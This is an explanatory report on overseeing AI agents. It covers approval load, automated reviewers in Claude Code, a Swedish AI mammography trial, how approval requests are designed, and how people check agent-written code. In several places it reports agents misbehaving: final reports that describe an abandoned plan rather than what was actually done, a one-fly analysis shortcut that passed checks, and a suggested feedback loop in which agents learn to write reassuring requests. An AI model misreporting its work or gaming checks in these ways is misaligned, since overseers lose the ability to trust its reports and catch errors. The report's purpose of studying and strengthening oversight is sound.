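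| 0.8% | 8 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.8% | 8 | 10 | 1.3 |

If the shop sent people only the irreversible 0.8%, it could give each request five times as long and still need well under half the staff. Anthropic's own model estimated the 0.8%, but it often could not distinguish real actions from simulated ones, and the share at a particular shop could be quite different. Some reversible actions are also worth holding for review. A bad restart, for example, loses sales even if the server comes back. But a company that sends 10% of requests to people should be able to explain why so many need it.

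### Single actions, whole plans and batches

The load also depends on how much each approval covers. Suppose an agent has to raise the prices of 400 products by 3%. The shop could ask an engineer to approve each change, the plan as a whole, or a list of all 400 new prices before they go live.

An engineer who has to approve 400 changes one at a time will probably miss a misplaced decimal point that cuts a product's price from $499 to $5.14. Approving each change separately also hides harm that builds up over several steps, each of which looks reasonable.

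Approving the plan takes one decision, and people seem to take such decisions seriously, since Claude Code users reject far more plans than individual actions. The engineer may notice that 3% is the wrong figure or that the supplier's contract forbids the increase, but will miss the misplaced decimal point because it isn't in the plan. Anthropic describes a similar internal incident. A user told an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent searched the company's computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A reviewer would have approved a plan to cancel the user's job, because the agent had not yet chosen which job to delete.

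Approving the changes as a list lets the engineer sort them by size, which puts the $5.14 product at the top. Errors that affect every row equally are harder to see this way. If the agent left sales tax out of all 400 prices, none would stand out. A list is also easy to approve with one careless click, and approving a list helps only with actions that can wait. When people review a batch after the agent has acted, they can correct the prices but not the sales already made.

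For work like this, a person at the shop could approve the plan, and software could check that every action stays within it and send any exceptions back to that person. In the price example, a fixed rule that blocks any increase other than 3% would catch the decimal-point error without anyone having to look for it. Catching the tax error would still depend on someone asking the right question about the plan.

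### How experienced users divide their attention

Anthropic published its usage study in February 2026, when Claude Code still asked for permission by default. New users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. That share rose to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's stop.

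Anthropic's interpretation of this is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, but with experience they switch to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. It concludes that effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, but does not require approving every action. The Decoder was more skeptical, writing that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

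The rise has other possible explanations. Users who have switched approvals off can no longer refuse a bad action and can stop it only by interrupting, so interruptions might go up without any increase in vigilance. People who have run hundreds of sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to stay. The study doesn't report how many interruptions prevented harm, and Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that developers mostly step in because the agent has misunderstood the task.

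Agents also become harder to watch as they work for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In the data from customers' own agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical when there are more steps. If so, people are less involved in the tasks that are hardest to follow.

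An agent can direct some of its reviewers' attention by asking for it. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may ask at the wrong moments, and an agent that has confidently misunderstood an instruction has no reason to ask.

### Automated reviewers as the default

In 2026 Anthropic moved most of these decisions from users to software. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automated reviewer in March as a trial for some customers, and in July Anthropic opened it to all Claude Code users. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. On 22 October Anthropic announced that the reviewer would also be the default in most other Claude apps on those plans from the following week. *Claude Code Complete User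 Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, except in a few configurations, such as the one for protected US health data, which still started with manual approval.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

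The main argument for the change is that, in Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did. It also disrupts little work, since it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff in Anthropic's March evaluation. Within Anthropic, it has stopped one agent from publishing an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload failed, and another from destroying training jobs that were running on hundreds of chips.

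A company can also improve an automated reviewer and measure the result, which is much harder to do with a tired engineer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer with artificial attacks, recommended changes, and then retested the improved version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

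The reviewer still misses dangerous actions, and the share it misses depends heavily on the test. In the March evaluation, it allowed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an outside comparison, found that harm occurred in 15% to 19% of tasks with existing automated approvers, compared with 20% with no approval. A high catch rate on clearly dangerous commands is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a company will avoid.

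In most of the March misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The user knows best what they agreed to, so a short question such as "Did you mean the shared copy as well?" would use their attention to supply information the software lacks.

The reviewer's value also depends on what it replaces. Any competent check is an improvement for users who had switched the prompts off, but Anthropic concedes that the change is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every request.

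Somebody also has to check the reviewer, but reading samples of its work will reveal little. Suppose two in every 1,000 requests are dangerous, as in the earlier example, and the shop's agents make 8,000 requests in an eight-hour day. A reviewer that misses 17% of the dangerous requests lets through about 2.7 a day. An engineer who read 100 randomly chosen approvals every day, and recognised every mistake, would find one of these about every 29 working days. Reading the blocked requests is quicker, but it shows only where the reviewer was too strict.

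The remaining approvers' work depends heavily on which requests they see. About one in 3,000 of the requests that the reviewer allows would be dangerous, and people are bad at finding anything so rare. With a 0.4% rate of wrong blocks, the reviewer would stop between five and six requests an hour, and nearly 30% of those would be dangerous. An engineer who judged the blocked requests would see dangerous ones several times a day and have time to think about each request. If the blocked requests all go back to the agent instead, the engineer rarely sees a dangerous request and gets little practice at recognising one.

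### The Swedish mammography trial

In European breast screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A trial at four Swedish sites randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which software decided how much human attention each case got (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

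In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas in the images with higher scores. Radiologists first read each image without the marks, then turned them on, and made the final decision about whether to call a woman back for more tests.

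| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The difference in detection had not been statistically significant in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

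Some of the extra cancers found at screening could be harmless, so the trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Chance could explain that difference, but the result met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

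The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the risk scores. They hoped that knowing cancer was more common among the high-risk images would make the radiologists less likely to overlook it there, and that knowing it was rare among the others would reduce false alarms. The radiologists did not simply obey the software. They were told to recall women in the highest risk group unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

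The trial supports sorting by risk, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sorting and how much from the marks on the images. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores, whereas a person might never see an agent's action that the automated reviewer allows. The closest equivalent in a company would be to have one person review each ordinary request and two review each dangerous one, but at 1,000 requests an hour that would still be far too much to read.

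Cancer registries and follow-up eventually reveal many of the cancers that screening missed, so researchers can use them to check how the software sorted the images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* used past examinations to compare the software version in the Swedish trial with a newer one. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, so under the Swedish rules a single radiologist would have read most of the images from those cases, though some of the cancers may not have been visible yet. Updating the software would have changed which women got a second reader. A company that updates its automated reviewer likewise changes which requests reach a person, so it needs to measure again what the reviewer misses.

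## Giving the approver the information to judge

If the online shop sends people only irreversible actions to approve, an engineer can spend ten minutes on each request. The contents of the request determine how useful that time is. An engineer who gets only a one-line summary must either look for the missing facts or approve without them.

### What one request should contain

An approver needs to know what the user asked for, exactly what the agent will do and to what, what the action will change, and whether anyone can undo it. The approver also needs to know what evidence supports the action and what the agent has already done. The developers in the study by Salerno and colleagues cared about much the same things, including whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

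Suppose the engineer tells the server agent to delete old test storage but keep anything with customer data. The agent finds a storage volume that no server is using and asks to delete it. A bad request would read, "Volume data-07 is unused and safe to delete. Removing it will cut storage costs. Approve?" A good request would give the engineer these facts.

| Question | Content of the request | Source |
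|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask for? | "Delete old test storage. Keep anything with customer data." | The engineer's saved instruction |
| What exactly will the agent do? | Delete volume data-07 in the live account | The command waiting to run |
| What will change? | The archive of customers' past orders will disappear, and the yearly accounts job will fail | Storage inventory and job schedule |
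| Can anyone undo it? | No, there is no other copy | Backup system |
| What supports it? | No server has used the volume for 90 days, but the agent has not looked at its contents | Access log and action log |
| What has the agent already done? | Deleted five test volumes and removed this one's deletion lock | Action log |

The engineer can now refuse within seconds. If the volume had held test data, the same table would have made approval just as easy. The bad request contains only the conclusion that the volume is safe to delete and none of the facts that contradict it.

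The third row is often the hardest to fill in, because a command's effects may not be clear from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a prompt in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks the user to approve a dense script of several commands. The script changes only one word in one file. The researchers built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so the user can review a list of changed, deleted and renamed files. This method doesn't work for a payment or an email, so the approver has to rely on a prediction of its effects.

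### Testing what to show

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much such information helps. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 proposed actions each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

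Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

| What the request showed | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

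The last version combined the facts in one statement: the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. It highlighted the log entries that supported this statement but left the volunteer to decide whether the action broke the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. Organising them seemed to reduce harmful approvals further, but each version had only 20 people, so the true effect could be anything from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to four points more. Volunteers with more information also refused more of the harmless actions, so they may have become warier in general. General wariness can explain only a small part of the result, because refusals rose by about six points for harmless actions and 31 points for harmful ones.

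Real approvers would probably do worse, because far fewer than half of their requests are harmful. The single statement also gave no advantage when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such actions with the statement and seven of 30 with the log. Every statement they read was correct, and Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people notice when one is wrong. In a separate test, the software that would have to find these problems in practice detected 107 of 120 violations.

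Volunteers spent about twice as long on the best version as on the short description, so a company can expect people to read such requests properly only if it sends few of them.

### Long logs and short summaries

Reading an agent's full log can take the approver a long time, even when the answer is short. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, so an approver would have to read for about half an hour to check an answer of two city names.

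Most of an agent's log is irrelevant to checking its answer. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by web-browsing agents. The runs averaged about 12 steps, but a person needed only three of them to verify the result. The rest were mostly scrolling, dead ends and failed clicks. The paper's tool picks out the pages the answer depends on and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters still in place, so the user can interact with the pages as well as read them. It saved 14 people time and effort on the tasks they completed correctly. But it missed about 14% of the pages that mattered, and any of the missed pages could contain the error.

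An agent's own summary is much shorter than its log, but it can mislead the approver. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs in a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. A typical report referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is reasonable, since few users want to hear about every file the agent opened, but reports covered no more of the work in sessions that later needed human correction. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. An approver who relies on such a report may believe that the agent followed a plan it had abandoned.

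### More confidence without more accuracy

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use these records. Each study used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft, and had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and followed its work through a display of its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. One task was to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. Another participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart contained two.

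The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linked to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because an agent can choose sensible steps and still carry one out badly.

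For the final study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
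| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught wrong answers faster with the new display, but they did not catch more of them. With the ordinary display, they were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so their doubt was a useful warning. With the new display, that difference disappeared. Each average is based on only 11 wrong acceptances, so the size of the change is very uncertain. If the change is real, an approver who looks more closely only when something feels wrong could not rely on that feeling to find errors.

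The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as complete got a green tick. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays. An engineer at work would rarely redo the task.

### Seeing only what the agent chose

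*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people supervising an agent on web pages designed to manipulate users. Each of the 16 tasks contained one trick, such as a pre-ticked consent box for sharing personal data. The 22 participants did half of the tasks themselves. For the other half, they watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's web agent, and could pause it or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

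Tang and colleagues report that people avoided the tricks more often in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent, but their detailed results show an improvement in only ten. In four others, everyone avoided the trick either way, and in the remaining two, people did worse when supervising. The agent, Operator, accounts for some of the improvement. In earlier tests without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five tasks, the share of supervisors who avoided the trick ranged from 25% to 82%.

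Supervisors often avoided a trick without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made its choices.

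Tang and colleagues recommend that a confirmation request show what the agent inspected and which options it considered. For the storage volume, one option might be to move the files to cheaper storage, which would also cut costs but could be undone. An agent may not mention such options or its assumptions unless prompted. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitoring software can find both important choices that an agent never raised with its user and evidence that the user can check.

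### What biologists needed to see

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on routine analyses. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory averages each fly's speed and then averages across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the researchers at first counted the run as a success. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. The final figures did not include the number of flies averaged, which would have revealed the shortcut.

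Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher checked this with a plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate as a fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes seconds and doesn't require reading logs, but thinking of it requires a biologist's knowledge.

A serious error can be invisible even in that plot. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this shifts every label by one video frame. The program runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible, so someone would have to compare a few labels with the video itself to find the mistake.

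Passi and Singh argue that designers should aim for "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency, meaning the few cues that let a person recognise a failure in time to act. The cases show that the useful cues depend on the work, so a general-purpose summary is unlikely to be enough, though selected cases from one laboratory cannot show how common such failures are. For the agent's request to restart the shop's application, a chart of memory use marked with the times of scheduled jobs could serve the same purpose as the leg plot, by showing the engineer that the stock-taking job was using the memory and would soon finish.

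### Evidence from independent records

Agents have sometimes given false accounts of their own actions, so the evidence in a request should come from records the agent cannot write or change. In the design by Hossain and colleagues, a separate recorder captures the commands the agent actually issues, and the system checks again if the details change after the person has reviewed them. The agent's explanation may still reveal a misunderstanding of the task, but the request should label the explanation as the agent's own account.

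Independent records can have gaps too. When the researchers removed part of the record, their software detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%. A request should list the missing facts so that the approver doesn't mistake a gap in the record for a sign that nothing happened.

A company could also have a second language model compare the agent's account with the log, but that model needs testing too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model and a human coder check 99 of the agents' claims against the log. The model marked 66 as supported, and the human marked 36. They used a small model from 2025, so a newer one might do better.

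### The approval feedback loop

Developers often train language models on people's reactions to their output. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could make agents' requests less informative over time. They describe a loop in which a tired approver accepts requests that read smoothly, and the developer treats each approval as a sign of good work. Training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans, which encourage the next approver to read even less carefully. This could happen without any developer intending it, wherever training rewards approval and approval depends partly on how the request is worded.

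Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and report no experiment that tests it. Two findings support parts of it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred chatbots that agreed with them, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a clearer display could make people more confident in wrong answers. Neither finding shows that training on approvals makes an agent's requests more reassuring. The loop would be weaker if developers rewarded agents for independently checked results.

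Researchers could test for this loop directly by training one copy of an agent on approvals and another on independently checked results. Fresh reviewers would then judge requests from both copies, some with planted errors. If the loop is real, the reviewers should miss more errors in requests from the copy trained on approvals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that companies already using agents should track whether an agent's style becomes more confident as its overseers show signs of fatigue.

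A company that buys its agent usually has no say in how the developer trains it. But the company can still design the form for approval requests and fill in most of it from its own records, which leaves the agent less room to reassure the approver.

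## Checking finished work

When the server agent submits its new settings in the afternoon, the engineer at the online shop has much more to check than when answering a permission prompt. Finished work contains many decisions that nobody approved separately, and the engineer must judge whether together they do what the shop needs, even in situations the agent's instructions didn't cover.

The engineer has hours to check the settings and can test them on a copy of the servers as often as necessary, but how much the tests reveal depends largely on which situations the engineer tries.

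Reading an agent's work can be slow. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. One had to spend quite a while understanding an agent's code before they could make a tiny change, something like a font size. Others said they have to review the work again whenever an agent fixes a fault, because the agent may have changed something else.

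### Why passing tests is weak evidence

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A pass shows that the program works on that input. Suppose 20 of every 100 changes an agent makes are faulty, and the tests reject half of the faulty changes and none of the correct ones. Ninety changes pass, and ten of those are faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of a fault only from 20% to 11%.

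*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks used to compare coding agents. In one task, Django, a popular framework for building websites, has to pass on a database password as text, so a correct solution converts a password stored as a number. The original test tried only a password that was already text, and 25 solutions without the conversion passed it.

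Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 solutions from 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that Yu and colleagues found a flaw in their first version: for 53 of the 500 problems, it included tests tied to the details of one particular solution. They revised or removed those tests before counting, but any they missed would make the 19.8% too high.

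Human reviewers are stricter than automated tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by AI. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the reviewers' own inconsistency, as they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted. Some of their objections were about style, so not all of the rejected changes were broken. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and the agents had no chance to respond to criticism.

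Agents also write tests for their own work. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SWEPatchTest* that such tests can fail on the original faulty program and pass on a correct repair, as they should, yet also pass on a wrong repair. An agent that has misread the requirement may well write tests that repeat the mistake.

Checking the tests instead of the code is also hard. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion (a line of code that specifies what must be true of the function's result). The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. They were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall, and poor ones made people more confident.

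One faulty assertion in the paper is for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The assertion skips pairs of equal numbers, even though the distance between them is zero. It looks sensible, and the mistake shows only when someone tries a list with a repeated number.

### Thirty-six people and the silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people find silent defects, which are defects that pass the supplied checks. The 36 participants each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one contained a silent defect, and one failed the checks, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them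 that the checks covered only basic functionality. After the first round, they saw how their solutions had done.

They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second (one outcome is missing). In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high in these cases as in the resolved ones, at 4.12 compared with 4.30 in the first round and 3.94 compared with 4.22 in the second.

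Asking reviewers whether they are sure therefore reveals very little, but asking whether they checked more thoroughly than usual may reveal more. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the defect they resolved than for the one they missed. These ratings were useful only for comparing a person's own tasks, because people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others.

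Tasks took an average of 10.8 minutes when people resolved a defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed one. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into repairing the defect, so requiring every review to last ten minutes would not necessarily help. People who resolved a defect also spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rates did not reliably predict whether people would succeed.

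The resolution rate rose with self-rated Python skill, from 16.7% among six beginners to 39.1% among 23 intermediate programmers and 57.1% among seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The beginner and advanced groups are too small for precise estimates, but companies choosing reviewers should probably value knowledge of the work over experience with agents.

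The researchers also traced how far each person got with each silent defect.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not resolve it | 4 |
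| Resolved it | 28 |
| Total | 71 |

Most people did check. They usually failed because they never tried anything that could have exposed the defect. Once they had evidence of it in front of them, they resolved it in 26 of 35 cases. (The other two resolved cases did not involve a targeted test.)

### The missing refunds

One function had to calculate what each member of a business owed by adding up approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds as well.

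Suppose a member has an approved charge of $40. The table compares three tests that a reviewer might run.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty function |
|---|---|---|
| The $40 charge alone | $40 | $40 |
| The $40 charge and a cancelled charge of $15 | $40 | $40 |
| The $40 charge and a refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

The correct and faulty functions give the same answer on the second test, so passing it doesn't show whether a function handles refunds correctly. The test looks careful because it covers one of the special cases in the requirement, but only the last test distinguishes the two functions.

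Nine of the 12 people who met this defect resolved it, the best result for any of the six functions. The worst result was one person in 12, for a function that merged overlapping classes in a timetable. The agent had written "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so the function merged a class that ended at ten o'clock with one that began at ten in the same room. A test with two back-to-back classes would have exposed the fault. Because results varied so much between defects, the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

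Seeing the agent fail may briefly sharpen attention. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct function came in between. Only six people were in the second group. The difference remained after adjustment for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. Overall, people did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than on those before it (40% and 39%).

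The functions were short and nothing depended on them. One participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes. But a third of the functions contained a silent defect and another third failed openly, which should have made people more suspicious than they would be at work. This suspicion may partly explain the better results in the second round, since one person reported checking more thoroughly after learning that a first-round solution had failed.

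### Four shortcuts

The developers in the Microsoft interviews described using four shortcuts to review an agent's work. Several treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done. They had often worked out the plan with the agent beforehand, and reading it is much quicker than reading code.

Checking only the plan fails when the agent departs from it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs by a coding agent using four older models and found that it sometimes left out steps, changed their order or added others. With one model, GPT-5 mini, the agent usually skipped reproducing the fault before repairing it. Checking only the plan also fails when the agent follows it badly. A plan for the billing function could correctly list "subtract refunds", and a reviewer who read only the plan would approve the faulty code.

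Developers also took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One suggested that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. That would require tests for everything the customer wants, and the Django password shows how easy it is to leave something out.

Skimming was common too. A quick look at the changed files can reveal that one is missing or that a function is unnecessary, but is unlikely to reveal a wrong comparison sign in a timetable. Some developers also skimmed the agent's own summary. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, found that inaccurate reports by agents made up a growing share of the problems developers objected to, although the problems as a whole became less common.

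Developers tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Someone new to a language can notice odd-looking lines but may not know which precautions are missing.

Another developer gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. But if the same missing fact misleads both, they could be wrong together up to 10% of the time. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a small test of whether AI reviewers could find faults that only someone familiar with an industry's conventions would recognise, such as an insurance calculation that always divides by 365 days. The reviewers found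 anywhere from none to all of the faults, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. Two agents that miss such a convention would probably agree on the wrong answer.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody has time to examine everything an agent does. That is a fair defence of using them on small or unimportant tasks. But the study relies on developers' accounts from the summer of 2025 and did not measure how many faults the shortcuts let through.

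### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that developers at a software company reversed a larger share of changes after the company began accepting far more agent-written code. An increase might be expected if people miss most silent defects. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it joins the shared code. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company had labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

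Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in human review across 224 organisations. In June 2026, AI-assisted pull requests there received 36% as many human comments per thousand lines as all pull requests had in early 2024.

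Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality. The decline supports this, because if thinner review had let through many changes that quickly broke the product, developers would have had to undo them. It could also mean that much of the lost human review had been catching little.

But a reversal happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. A refund error that no customer has reported, for example, will not lead to a reversal. Developers may also prefer to correct a fault with a new change. In a study by He and colleagues, bug fixes per developer rose to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether these fixes repaired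 old faults or new ones. After an AI-written change, the developer responsible for it was more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but the likelihood of submitting a new feature rose by about the same amount, which suggests that the developers were just busier.

The number of reversals can also grow while their share of all changes stays stable. Reversals per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level. If 2 of every 100 changes had been reversals before, there would now be 2.8 reversals among 180 changes. The share would have fallen from 2% to 1.6%, but the company would have 40% more reversals to deal with. Much of the growth came in the last few months of the study, so slow-acting faults in those changes had little time to appear.

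The two studies are compatible, because Dissanayake and colleagues planted their defects and so could not measure how often agents produce them. Suppose 2% of changes contain a silent defect and reviewers miss 61% of those, as the participants did. Then about 1.2% of changes would go into use with a silent defect. A developer who submits 44 changes a month would add about one such defect every two months, and it might never show up in the reversals. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how serious the defects are, which could range from a misplaced button to a failure that stops the shop from taking payments.

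### A procedure for checking finished work

In the experiment, people most often failed because they ran no test that could have exposed the defect, so a better check has to begin with choosing what to test. The engineer should first restate the requirement in their own words, before reading the agent's plan, summary or tests. For the new settings, the engineer might write, "Stop the application's memory from filling up, without interrupting purchases or any job that runs at night." The restatement should include exceptions and any business conventions that the code doesn't show. An engineer who can't write the restatement should ask whoever requested the work.

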